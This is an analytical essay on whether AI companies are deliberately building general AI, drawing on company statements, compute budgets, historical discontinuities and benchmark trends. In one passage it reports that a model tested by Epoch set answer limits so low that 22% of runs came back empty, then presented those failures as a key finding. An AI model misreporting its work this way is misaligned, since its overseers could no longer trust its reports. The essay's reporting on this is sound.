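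On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* set out the company's position at more length. It favours an industry in which many companies can succeed over a race with one winner. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The next day, Altman told an audience in Las Vegas that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). These statements are largely compatible, because OpenAI is proposing to limit how smart AI becomes and how fast, while still building smarter AI.

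In the November essay, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it, along with other tests, to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model typically gives a probability of 1/8 to the word that comes next, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. If better training raises the typical probability to 1/4, perplexity falls to 4.

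OpenAI treats perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a measure of intelligence, and it describes publishing its progress on that score as commercially sensitive. It evidently doesn't share the view of text prediction as a narrow task, which gave rise to the idea that language models became general by accident. A developer that lowers perplexity because it believes this makes a model more intelligent is pursuing general ability on purpose.

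However, perplexity is still a proxy for general ability. Two models with the same perplexity could differ a great deal at planning a project or running a laboratory. Ngo worried about this situation, where a developer wants general ability but can only optimise for something easier to measure. The essay is therefore good evidence that developers want generality, but not very good evidence that generality will improve as smoothly as perplexity does.

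### Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Chinese developers

DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI before OpenAI existed. For years they summed up their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. This slogan states their aim very directly, but it doesn't commit Google, which bought the company in 2014, to anything. DeepMind has also built AlphaFold and other specialised systems, and its founders always presented such scientific tools as part of the plan. So a developer can aim for AGI and still spend years on narrow work.

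Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2024 that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. In a letter in July 2025 he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and contrasted this with other companies' plans to automate all valuable work centrally. By then, Fortune (2025) reports, Meta was investing $14.3 billion in the data company Scale and had hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a superintelligence team. Like Altman's personal AGI, a personal superintelligence would be a general system that works for one person, and neither man is proposing to replace it with a set of narrow services.

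Anthropic is the best example of a company whose vocabulary could mislead someone searching for the term "AGI". It describes its mission as helping the world get safely through the transition to transformative AI, which concerns AI's consequences rather than what the company will build. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he dislikes the term "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI". But the essay describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. Such a system would be general by any of the usual definitions.

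In late October 2026 Anthropic filed for a public share offering, as Parekh notes. That makes it riskier for the company to mislead anyone about its plans. About five weeks later Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

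Anthropic is trying to sell shares, so delaying its next product by at least six weeks costs it more than publishing an essay. The delay is also indirect evidence about what Anthropic expects to build. Amodei's main worry was that AI might soon be able to build more powerful versions of itself without human involvement, and a translation service would not need a delay of this kind. But a company can expect self-improving AI without wanting it, so the delay is more relevant to whether AGI agents are feasible than to whether Anthropic is aiming for one.

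The leading Chinese developers have been at least as explicit. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told Chinese interviewers in 2023 and 2024 that AGI was the goal and that the company would concentrate on research into models instead of rushing to build applications. DeepSeek could afford to do this because it had the profits of Liang's investment fund behind it. Alibaba is a listed company that sells cloud computing and runs online shops. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the primary objective of its AI strategy. Wu had an obvious reason to say so, since investors were rewarding ambition in AI, but getting something wrong in remarks to a listed company's shareholders is somewhat riskier than getting it wrong in an interview.

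All of these companies have said they want systems with general abilities, which is enough to refute the literal claim that no serious developer will try to build AGI. They agree much less about agents. OpenAI and Meta both talk about systems that serve individual users' goals, and in the statements above, no company promises to build a system with open-ended goals of its own.

### Earlier counts of AGI projects

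Before large language models became widespread, it was less obvious who was working on AGI. A 2017 census by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found 45 AGI research and development projects in 30 countries. A 2020 update by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum found 72 in 37 countries. Both relied on public information, so any secret projects are missing.

The censuses covered projects doing research and development towards AGI, and the criteria were broad enough to include groups that might not have described themselves that way. In 2017, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European programme that mainly aimed to simulate the brain, stood out for their size. Many of the others were small groups in universities or companies.

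The counts show that dozens of groups were directly pursuing AGI before AI became profitable. But the totals are nearly useless for forecasting, because they give a project with a handful of researchers the same weight as DeepMind. Within five years of the 2017 count, some of the 45 projects mattered far more than others. The rise from 45 to 72 may also partly reflect a more thorough search.

### What researchers want, and why a minority is enough

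Most AI researchers don't work for any of these companies. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds of them were academics. When asked about priorities, 77% chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% chose pursuing AGI directly.

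The question made people choose between two compatible goals, so the 77% who put the balance of risk and benefit first could still want AGI very much. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. An OpenAI employee who sincerely held that view would have to pick the 77% answer, even though the company says it is building AGI.

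Some respondents probably also thought that direct pursuit wouldn't work. In the same survey, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered in early 2025, before much of the recent progress. Researchers who have since become more optimistic about these methods might also answer the question about priorities differently. The survey is decent evidence that only a minority of respondents prioritized pursuing AGI directly. It provides little evidence about whether anyone will build AGI, because that doesn't require most researchers to make it a priority.

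A company needs only a fairly small number of capable people who are willing to do the work. In August 2025, Altman estimated that tens or hundreds of thousands of people worldwide were probably capable of the research needed for superintelligence, according to Fortune. If the number were only 20,000, and they had the same priorities as the people in the AAAI survey, 23% of them, or 4,600, would favour direct pursuit of AGI. That would be enough to staff several large research groups, even if all the others refused to join.

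People who want to build AGI apply to the companies that say they are building it, while people who think it foolish or dangerous are more likely to stay in universities or leave. A survey dominated by academics and a poll of OpenAI's staff could therefore give nearly opposite results and both be accurate. The companies' high pay and enormous computing power also attract people who have no strong view about AGI and want to do interesting work.

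Researchers who don't aim to build AGI can still help others build it. A university researcher may publish a cheaper way to train a model because she wants to analyse medical scans, and a company may then use it to train a general-purpose model. For her, any contribution to AGI is a side effect. Yudkowsky allowed for such side effects even though he rejected the side-effect view. But someone still has to choose which technologies to combine and pay for the result, and in that step the aims of a few companies matter far more than those of the field as a whole.

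## What developers spend on and train for

If companies are pursuing generality directly, they should put most of their effort into a few large models that all their products share, and spend money on the next model well before customers pay for it. If the services view is right, they should train many separate specialists, each justified by customer demand. On the side-effect view, they should train for particular products, such as a coding assistant, and get wider abilities without aiming for them.

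These predictions overlap. A company with no interest in AGI might still build one large model because that is the cheapest way to supply many products, and it would have to pay for its computing power before it could sell anything. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a company could have earned more in the short run by doing something else.

### How developers divide their computing power

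The best figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of that year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27% of this went on serving paying customers, and at least 66% went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

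Only outside estimates are available for OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts its research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI, the research group that published the analysis, cites press reports of $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models). The split between research and development and inference was roughly even in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

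| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | at least 66% |

Anthropic's research share rose while its revenue grew 14-fold. If the company were relying mainly on its current product, that share would probably have fallen. Some of the increase may not be research, though, because Anthropic's figures include the work Claude does for Anthropic's staff, including the sales team. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of this internal use, at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and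 September 2026.

Anthropic also says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. Each dollar it spent serving them in the first half of 2026 brought in nearly $7, so it could probably have earned much more in the short run by moving chips from research to customers. Giving up that revenue is good evidence that Anthropic cares about more than current sales, but it doesn't show that the next model had to be broader. SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that training has become part of the cost of goods sold. A company whose rivals keep releasing better models has to keep training even if it only cares about next year's revenue.

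AI developers use most of their research compute for work such as running experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data and training models they don't release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs for released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, and among Chinese developers, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

Developers who keep testing general systems can avoid the jump that the side-effect argument predicts. A company that spends nine times as much on exploration as on the final run can easily afford such tests. But outsiders don't know what the experiments were. If nearly all of them were variations on language models, they would do little to uncover the different kind of AI that Byrnes expects.

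### Spending ahead of revenue

According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic spent 201% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025. Its revenue then overtook its compute costs, which were 55% of revenue a year later.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the company's future commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue.

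Anthropic can't cancel most of these deals unless the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the contract. The main exception is an agreement with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end with 90 days' notice from early 2027. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI projects $121 billion by 2028. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) observes that the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits.

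Developers would spend this way if they were pursuing AGI directly, but also if they were running an ordinary business. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which it links to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Data centres take a long time to build, so a company that waited for customers before ordering one would have no capacity to sell them. Thousands of specialised services would need data centres too. The size of the commitments shows how much demand Anthropic expects for AI, but it is weak evidence about whether the AI has to be general.

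### What the models practise

Developers first train a language model to predict text on nearly every subject, then train it further on chosen tasks. This later stage has become much more important. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the text-prediction training. By its rough figures, developers could spend $20 million on that training instead of $200 million.

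Reinforcement learning gives developers more direct control over what a model learns than text prediction does. Text prediction covers subjects such as organic chemistry and ancient Greek even if developers didn't choose them. In reinforcement learning, someone has to supply the problems and a way to score the answers, so it favours subjects in which software can do the scoring. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model, one of the more detailed public accounts, describes training on mathematics, code, science and logic, followed by a round that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The leading American companies publish much less about their mix of tasks, so outsiders can't tell what fraction is coding.

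Developers' customers give some indication of what they train for. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Code is also convenient to train on, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. For other occupations, developers have to find experts to write realistic tasks and grade the results. OpenAI's GDPval, a test from September 2025, covers work from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to American output. OpenAI presumably wants its models to get better at this work, although the test itself isn't training data.

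This looks fairly similar to what the side-effect view describes, since developers are optimising for tasks they can measure and sell, except that they train one model on all of them. A company that adds accounting, then law, then nursing paperwork to the same model's training is making it more general on purpose, even if each addition has its own customers. The experiments on training in a single field also suggest that the company would need to add many fields, because transfer to distant ones was patchy.

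Developers also train models for some tasks that hardly anyone pays for. For example, Google DeepMind gave Gemini extra training for the mathematics olympiad. That could reflect an interest in general reasoning, although a gold medal is also good advertising.

### One model behind many products

The services view is weakest on how many separate models developers train. Denain and Wu think any unreleased models OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai sold to customers probably came from a small amount of extra training on the "backbones" of their public models. Anthropic sells access to Claude for use in other companies' software and also puts it in its own applications. More than half of the customers who spend at least $100,000 a year used both in the third quarter of 2026, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. Anthropic's researchers, engineers and sales staff also use Claude.

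A company that only wants to sell a hundred narrow products might end up building a general model, because sharing one model across them can be cheaper. Suppose the company can train a separate specialist for each product at a cost of 10, or train one general model for 100 and adapt it to each product for 2. For *n* products, the specialists cost 10*n* and the shared model costs 100 + 2*n*, so sharing is cheaper from the 13th product onwards (126 instead of 130). At 100 products, it costs 300 instead of 1,000. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the higher cost of running a large model, which could reverse the result for a product with millions of users.

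MiniMax is a partial exception. It trains a video generator, Hailuo 02, separately from its language models. Denain and Wu's central estimate is that Hailuo 02 took about 40% of the compute for MiniMax's final training runs in 2025, though the range is wide, from $5 million to $51 million. Hailuo also brought in about a third of the company's revenue. Training seems to follow a particular product in this case, as the services view predicts, perhaps because generating video has less in common with MiniMax's other products.

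### Automated AI research as a goal

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached the first goal, with a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reports that the 2028 system would also be able to set its own research questions.

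Altman and Pachocki list the automated researcher first among OpenAI's three goals. They describe the 2028 target slightly more cautiously, saying they believe AI systems may by then be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff.

OpenAI also publishes measurements of its progress. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These numbers measure effort, but an agent can work for eight hours without producing anything useful. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once in over half of the cases.

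OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of research work, using Epoch AI's categories. Agents wrote a lot of code, and they increasingly monitored experiments and gave technical help. They still did very little high-level planning. In Drexler's account, such planning seemed the hardest part of research to separate from the rest, and the 2028 system will need it.

Anthropic reports similar changes. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 90% of contributions in September. Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next" and that it expects the gains to compound. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", Anthropic's term for the stage at which agents could build and train models themselves.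 He also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't reach that stage.

Anthropic's public forecasts are not entirely consistent. In May 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that in June the company said AI would most likely keep speeding up software engineering while people kept control of model research. Both forecasts could be right if people stay in charge of a process that no longer needs them, but that would be an odd arrangement for a company under pressure from competitors.

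Investors are also funding companies specifically for this purpose. The Information lists Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $650 million, and Inherent, which raised $50 million. A third company, Ricursive, raised $300 million to make AI tools for designing AI chips. This narrow product would fit easily into Drexler's picture of AI research as many loosely connected services.

#### How a company could get AGI this way without aiming for it

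A company with no interest in AGI could still want an automated researcher to save money. If better-chosen experiments had let Anthropic get the same results from 20% less compute for research and internal use, it would have saved about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026.

An AI built to do research might turn out to be general. To replace a human researcher completely, it would have to read unfamiliar papers, plan months of work, notice when a result is suspicious and explain its findings to the people who control the budget. An AI that could do all of this could probably do many other office jobs.

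The AI might instead remain a specialist in AI research and build other systems on request. If someone asked for an AI accountant, it would collect examples of accounting, write practice tasks, train a model and test it. If it did this for enough occupations, those systems together could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter without anyone having to choose AGI as a goal. This is Drexler's idea of a service that creates services.

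Coding makes this route more plausible because it is both a profitable product and a large part of AI research. A company that cared only about revenue from programmers could build much of an automated research intern along the way. This may be the best remaining version of the side-effect view, but that view expected a jump because developers would neglect the work, and OpenAI is not neglecting it. OpenAI has set a date for its automated researcher, measures its progress and puts people to work on whatever is holding it back.

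### Cheap models and companies that stay narrow

Most AI customers don't need the most capable system, and even the leading developers compete on cost. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Developers also sell smaller models, such as Anthropic's Haiku series and Google's Flash models, for customers who care more about price or speed.

Demand for small models is evidence against the view that customers will always pay for more ability. It supports the services view less than it might seem to, because Haiku and Flash are also general-purpose models, so customers who buy them are choosing a cheaper general system over a more expensive one.

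Some companies build AI for a single field. Waymo makes self-driving cars, Midjourney became known for generating images, and Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind, works on designing drugs. DeepL, which built its business on translation, is the closest to Drexler's favourite example. But in 2025 it announced an agent for general office work, which suggests that even a successful translation company can see a reason to broaden.

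Specialised tools also remain popular in science, and language models haven't displaced them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, slightly fewer than acknowledge specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. These figures don't measure how much each tool contributed, and a biologist who used a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph may not mention it.

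Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI accounting for around 10% to 15%. Google and Meta, for example, use some of their chips for other AI applications. These figures are based on who uses the chips, not how general the models are, so a bank that rents chips to run a general chatbot counts towards the share outside the leading developers. Building AGI doesn't require most researchers to aim for it or most chips to be used for it.

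### Why spending can't reveal motive

Two companies with identical budgets could have different goals. One might want AGI and sell coding tools to pay for it, while the other might want to sell coding tools and have found that broader models write better code. Both would spend heavily on research, each use one large model for several products, and try to automate their own researchers, so an observer couldn't tell from their budgets that only the first is pursuing AGI directly.

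In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the loss. Researchers may have moved the chips to other research so quickly because they were determined to keep making AI more capable by any available route, or simply because they had expensive chips and a list of experiments waiting.

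The difference between the two companies matters less to Christiano's argument than it seems. The argument requires developers to build mediocre general systems and keep improving them, and both companies would do so for as long as generality paid. But if it stopped paying and investors became unwilling to fund the next round of data centres, the company that wants coding revenue would cut broad research and keep the coding tools, while the company that wants AGI would try to protect the research. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far raised enough money to avoid that choice.

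## Whether general ability has arrived gradually or in jumps

Whatever their motives, the leading developers keep building and improving general systems. If Christiano is right, general ability should therefore rise fairly smoothly, whereas under the side-effect argument it should jump. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how common jumps are, and there are now several years of measurements for AI itself.

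### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress it represents at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years before a new invention took it to 800. The rise of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

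A jump counts as moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and as large if it equals at least 100. It is called "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives an example. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span for a suspension bridge grew by an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, or about 130 years of progress at that rate.

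AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Twelve of the 38 (32%) had a large, robust jump.

The 32% is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It treats the figure as something like an upper bound. But it had previously called the base rate "extremely low", and Grace (2020) writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

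In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He read briefly about each and judged whether its history contained a jump. He found a big jump in 12, or 24%. He then guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. These figures depend on his judgement, and he suspects that his interest in jumps led him to see too many.

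Both rates cover a technology's whole history, whereas a takeoff forecaster needs the chance of a jump at around the time of AGI. For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large robust jump at some point and, if there is one, about a 2% chance of it happening in any given year. Together these give a 5% to 6% chance for any particular decade. Sempere says he didn't reach these numbers in a principled way, but with odds this low, a forecaster who expects a jump at AGI has to rely heavily on arguments about AI itself.

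### Whether effort makes jumps rarer

Christiano's argument requires jumps to be rarer where many people are trying. Grace lists this as an open question, but AI Impacts' data offer some support. The group separated measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of performance close to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the six trends in performance averaged 0.3, none of them large. Six trends is a small sample, though, and AI Impacts didn't measure effort directly.

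The Paris Gun is a plausible case of neglect. The German army used it in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, which advanced the altitude record by 227 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. It was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, so its main use was to frighten Parisians.

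Flight is different, because people were trying hard. A newspaper had offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and several teams were competing when Alcock and Brown won it in 1919. They flew about four times as fast as the record ocean liner, which AI Impacts counts as a 351-year jump in crossing speed. But aircraft had been getting faster since 1903. Their speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and by then they were much faster than ships. The airspeed record had only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a jump of 19 years.

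An observer could have predicted a jump of this kind. Grace makes this point about the similar jump that intercontinental missiles caused in 1957. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent, so anyone following both trends could have expected the speed record to jump once rockets had the range.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Christiano's view. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so neglect can't explain the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction,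 and a chain reaction needs a critical mass. By the time anyone understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort. But AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of a given amount of explosive power.

Someone who expects AI to resemble the atomic bomb needs a reason to think that intelligence has a threshold like critical mass, or that a discovery as basic as fission is still to come. The two AI trends that AI Impacts checked don't provide one. Chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. Neither did image recognition accuracy when AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep learning boom, won the main contest in 2012.

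### What GPT-3 could do without separate training

Before 2020, developers usually gave a language model extra training for each task, such as translating or answering questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, described a model that often didn't need this training. A user could put a few examples of a task in the prompt, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern without a change to the network.

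The improvement in arithmetic looked especially abrupt. OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes to predict text. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. The largest, GPT-3, with 175 billion, got nearly all of them right, as well as about 80% of three-digit additions. OpenAI hadn't trained either model specifically to add.

OpenAI was looking for breadth. Its 2019 paper on GPT-2 was titled *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, and GPT-3 tested how much more a larger model could do. The result still resembles the side-effect view, since a skill appeared that nobody had trained for separately.

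Commenters on *A prior for technological discontinuities* disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a jump. One argued that it was almost a textbook case of continuous progress, because OpenAI had found a regular relationship between a model's size and how well it predicted text, and GPT-3 fit it. Another replied that a model could be on trend at predicting text and still jump in reasoning or writing code, but doubted that GPT-3 had. GPT-3 was also ten times as large as the previous largest model, a Microsoft model only four months older, so any jump may have come from a sudden increase in spending.

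### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected many examples of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On tasks such as three-digit addition and unscrambling words, models did little better than chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. If this were typical, a developer could increase computing power gradually and still get important abilities without warning.

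Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the sharpness came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's expected score is *p*^10.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of a perfect answer |
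|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A model that improves steadily at single symbols will seem to learn nothing for a long time and then learn the task quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring methods. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

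Strict scoring explains many of the sharp graphs, but it is often the right choice. An accountant can't use a ten-digit total with one wrong digit, so for her the model goes from useless to useful over a fairly short period, as aircraft did for people who wanted to cross the Atlantic. A researcher who measures accuracy on individual digits can see the change coming.

Scoring may not explain every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models scored near chance until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

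### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by assuming that each model has a single level of ability, *C*. Each test has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The model's expected score on the test is then

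1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models that never took the same test. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150.

Epoch calculated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten that trend with a record score of 174. The previous best was 169, from GPT-6 Astra, which came out roughly two months earlier. A five-point gain would take about four months at the trend rate, so by AI Impacts' method Fable 5.2 was only about two months ahead of the trend.

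Even that may be too precise. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had put Astra at 166, so Epoch's two published estimates for the model differ by three points, slightly more than Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. About a week after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it, so no company had pulled far ahead of the others.

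A change of pace in 2024 was probably more important. Epoch found in late 2025 that the index had risen nearly twice as fast since about April 2024 as it had before. Grace saw sharp changes in growth rate in 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. The 2024 change in AI seems to have happened without an obvious jump in the index.

### METR's measure of task length

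METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers estimated how long skilled people needed for about 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took from seconds to many hours. They ran models on the same tasks, fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to human time, and found the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The hour is how long a person would need, and the model itself might finish much faster.

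The best time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, then began to grow faster. METR estimated a little over two hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At the old pace, a model released that month would have reached a little over three hours. METR warned that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very noisy, ranging from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. But even six hours is well above the old trend. Later models are stronger, and measuring them requires longer tasks.

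AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is of little use for a trend this fast. At one doubling every seven months, ten years is about 17 doublings, so a model would have to go from one-hour tasks to tasks of more than 70 working years in a single step. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* made a similar calculation about spending. If a secret project had spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, the jump would have equaled slightly under four years of progress, because computing budgets were growing so quickly. A jump in AI could therefore fall far below the threshold and still transform an industry.

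### Similar scores and different abilities

An average can rise smoothly even if every ability in it jumps. Suppose an index averages scores on 100 skills, and each month two of them go from 0% to 100% overnight. The index then rises steadily by two points a month. It would show a jump only if many skills arrived together. A smooth index is therefore good evidence against many tested abilities arriving at once, but it can't be used to predict which ability will arrive next.

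Lee gives an example of how much the index's averaging hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 166 was two points above Claude Fable 5.1's. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. The later GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 economically valuable fields, but in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it bad at software engineering.

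Epoch also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades them by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October. In one pilot experiment, Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

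The gap was much wider in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the index. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one organisation, so a bank or a hospital might rank the two models differently.

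Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing) describes the same unevenness from the user's side. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it does expert-level work in several fields but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

Unevenness in an AI's skills could itself cause a jump. In a job that needs ten skills, an AI with nine can't replace the worker, but gaining the tenth might suddenly let it do so. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to sell, so cycling could suddenly become safer. But AI Impacts also argues that people rarely have to replace a worker all at once. Epoch's experience supports this. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt,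 and Epoch now partly automates that step while its staff do the rest.

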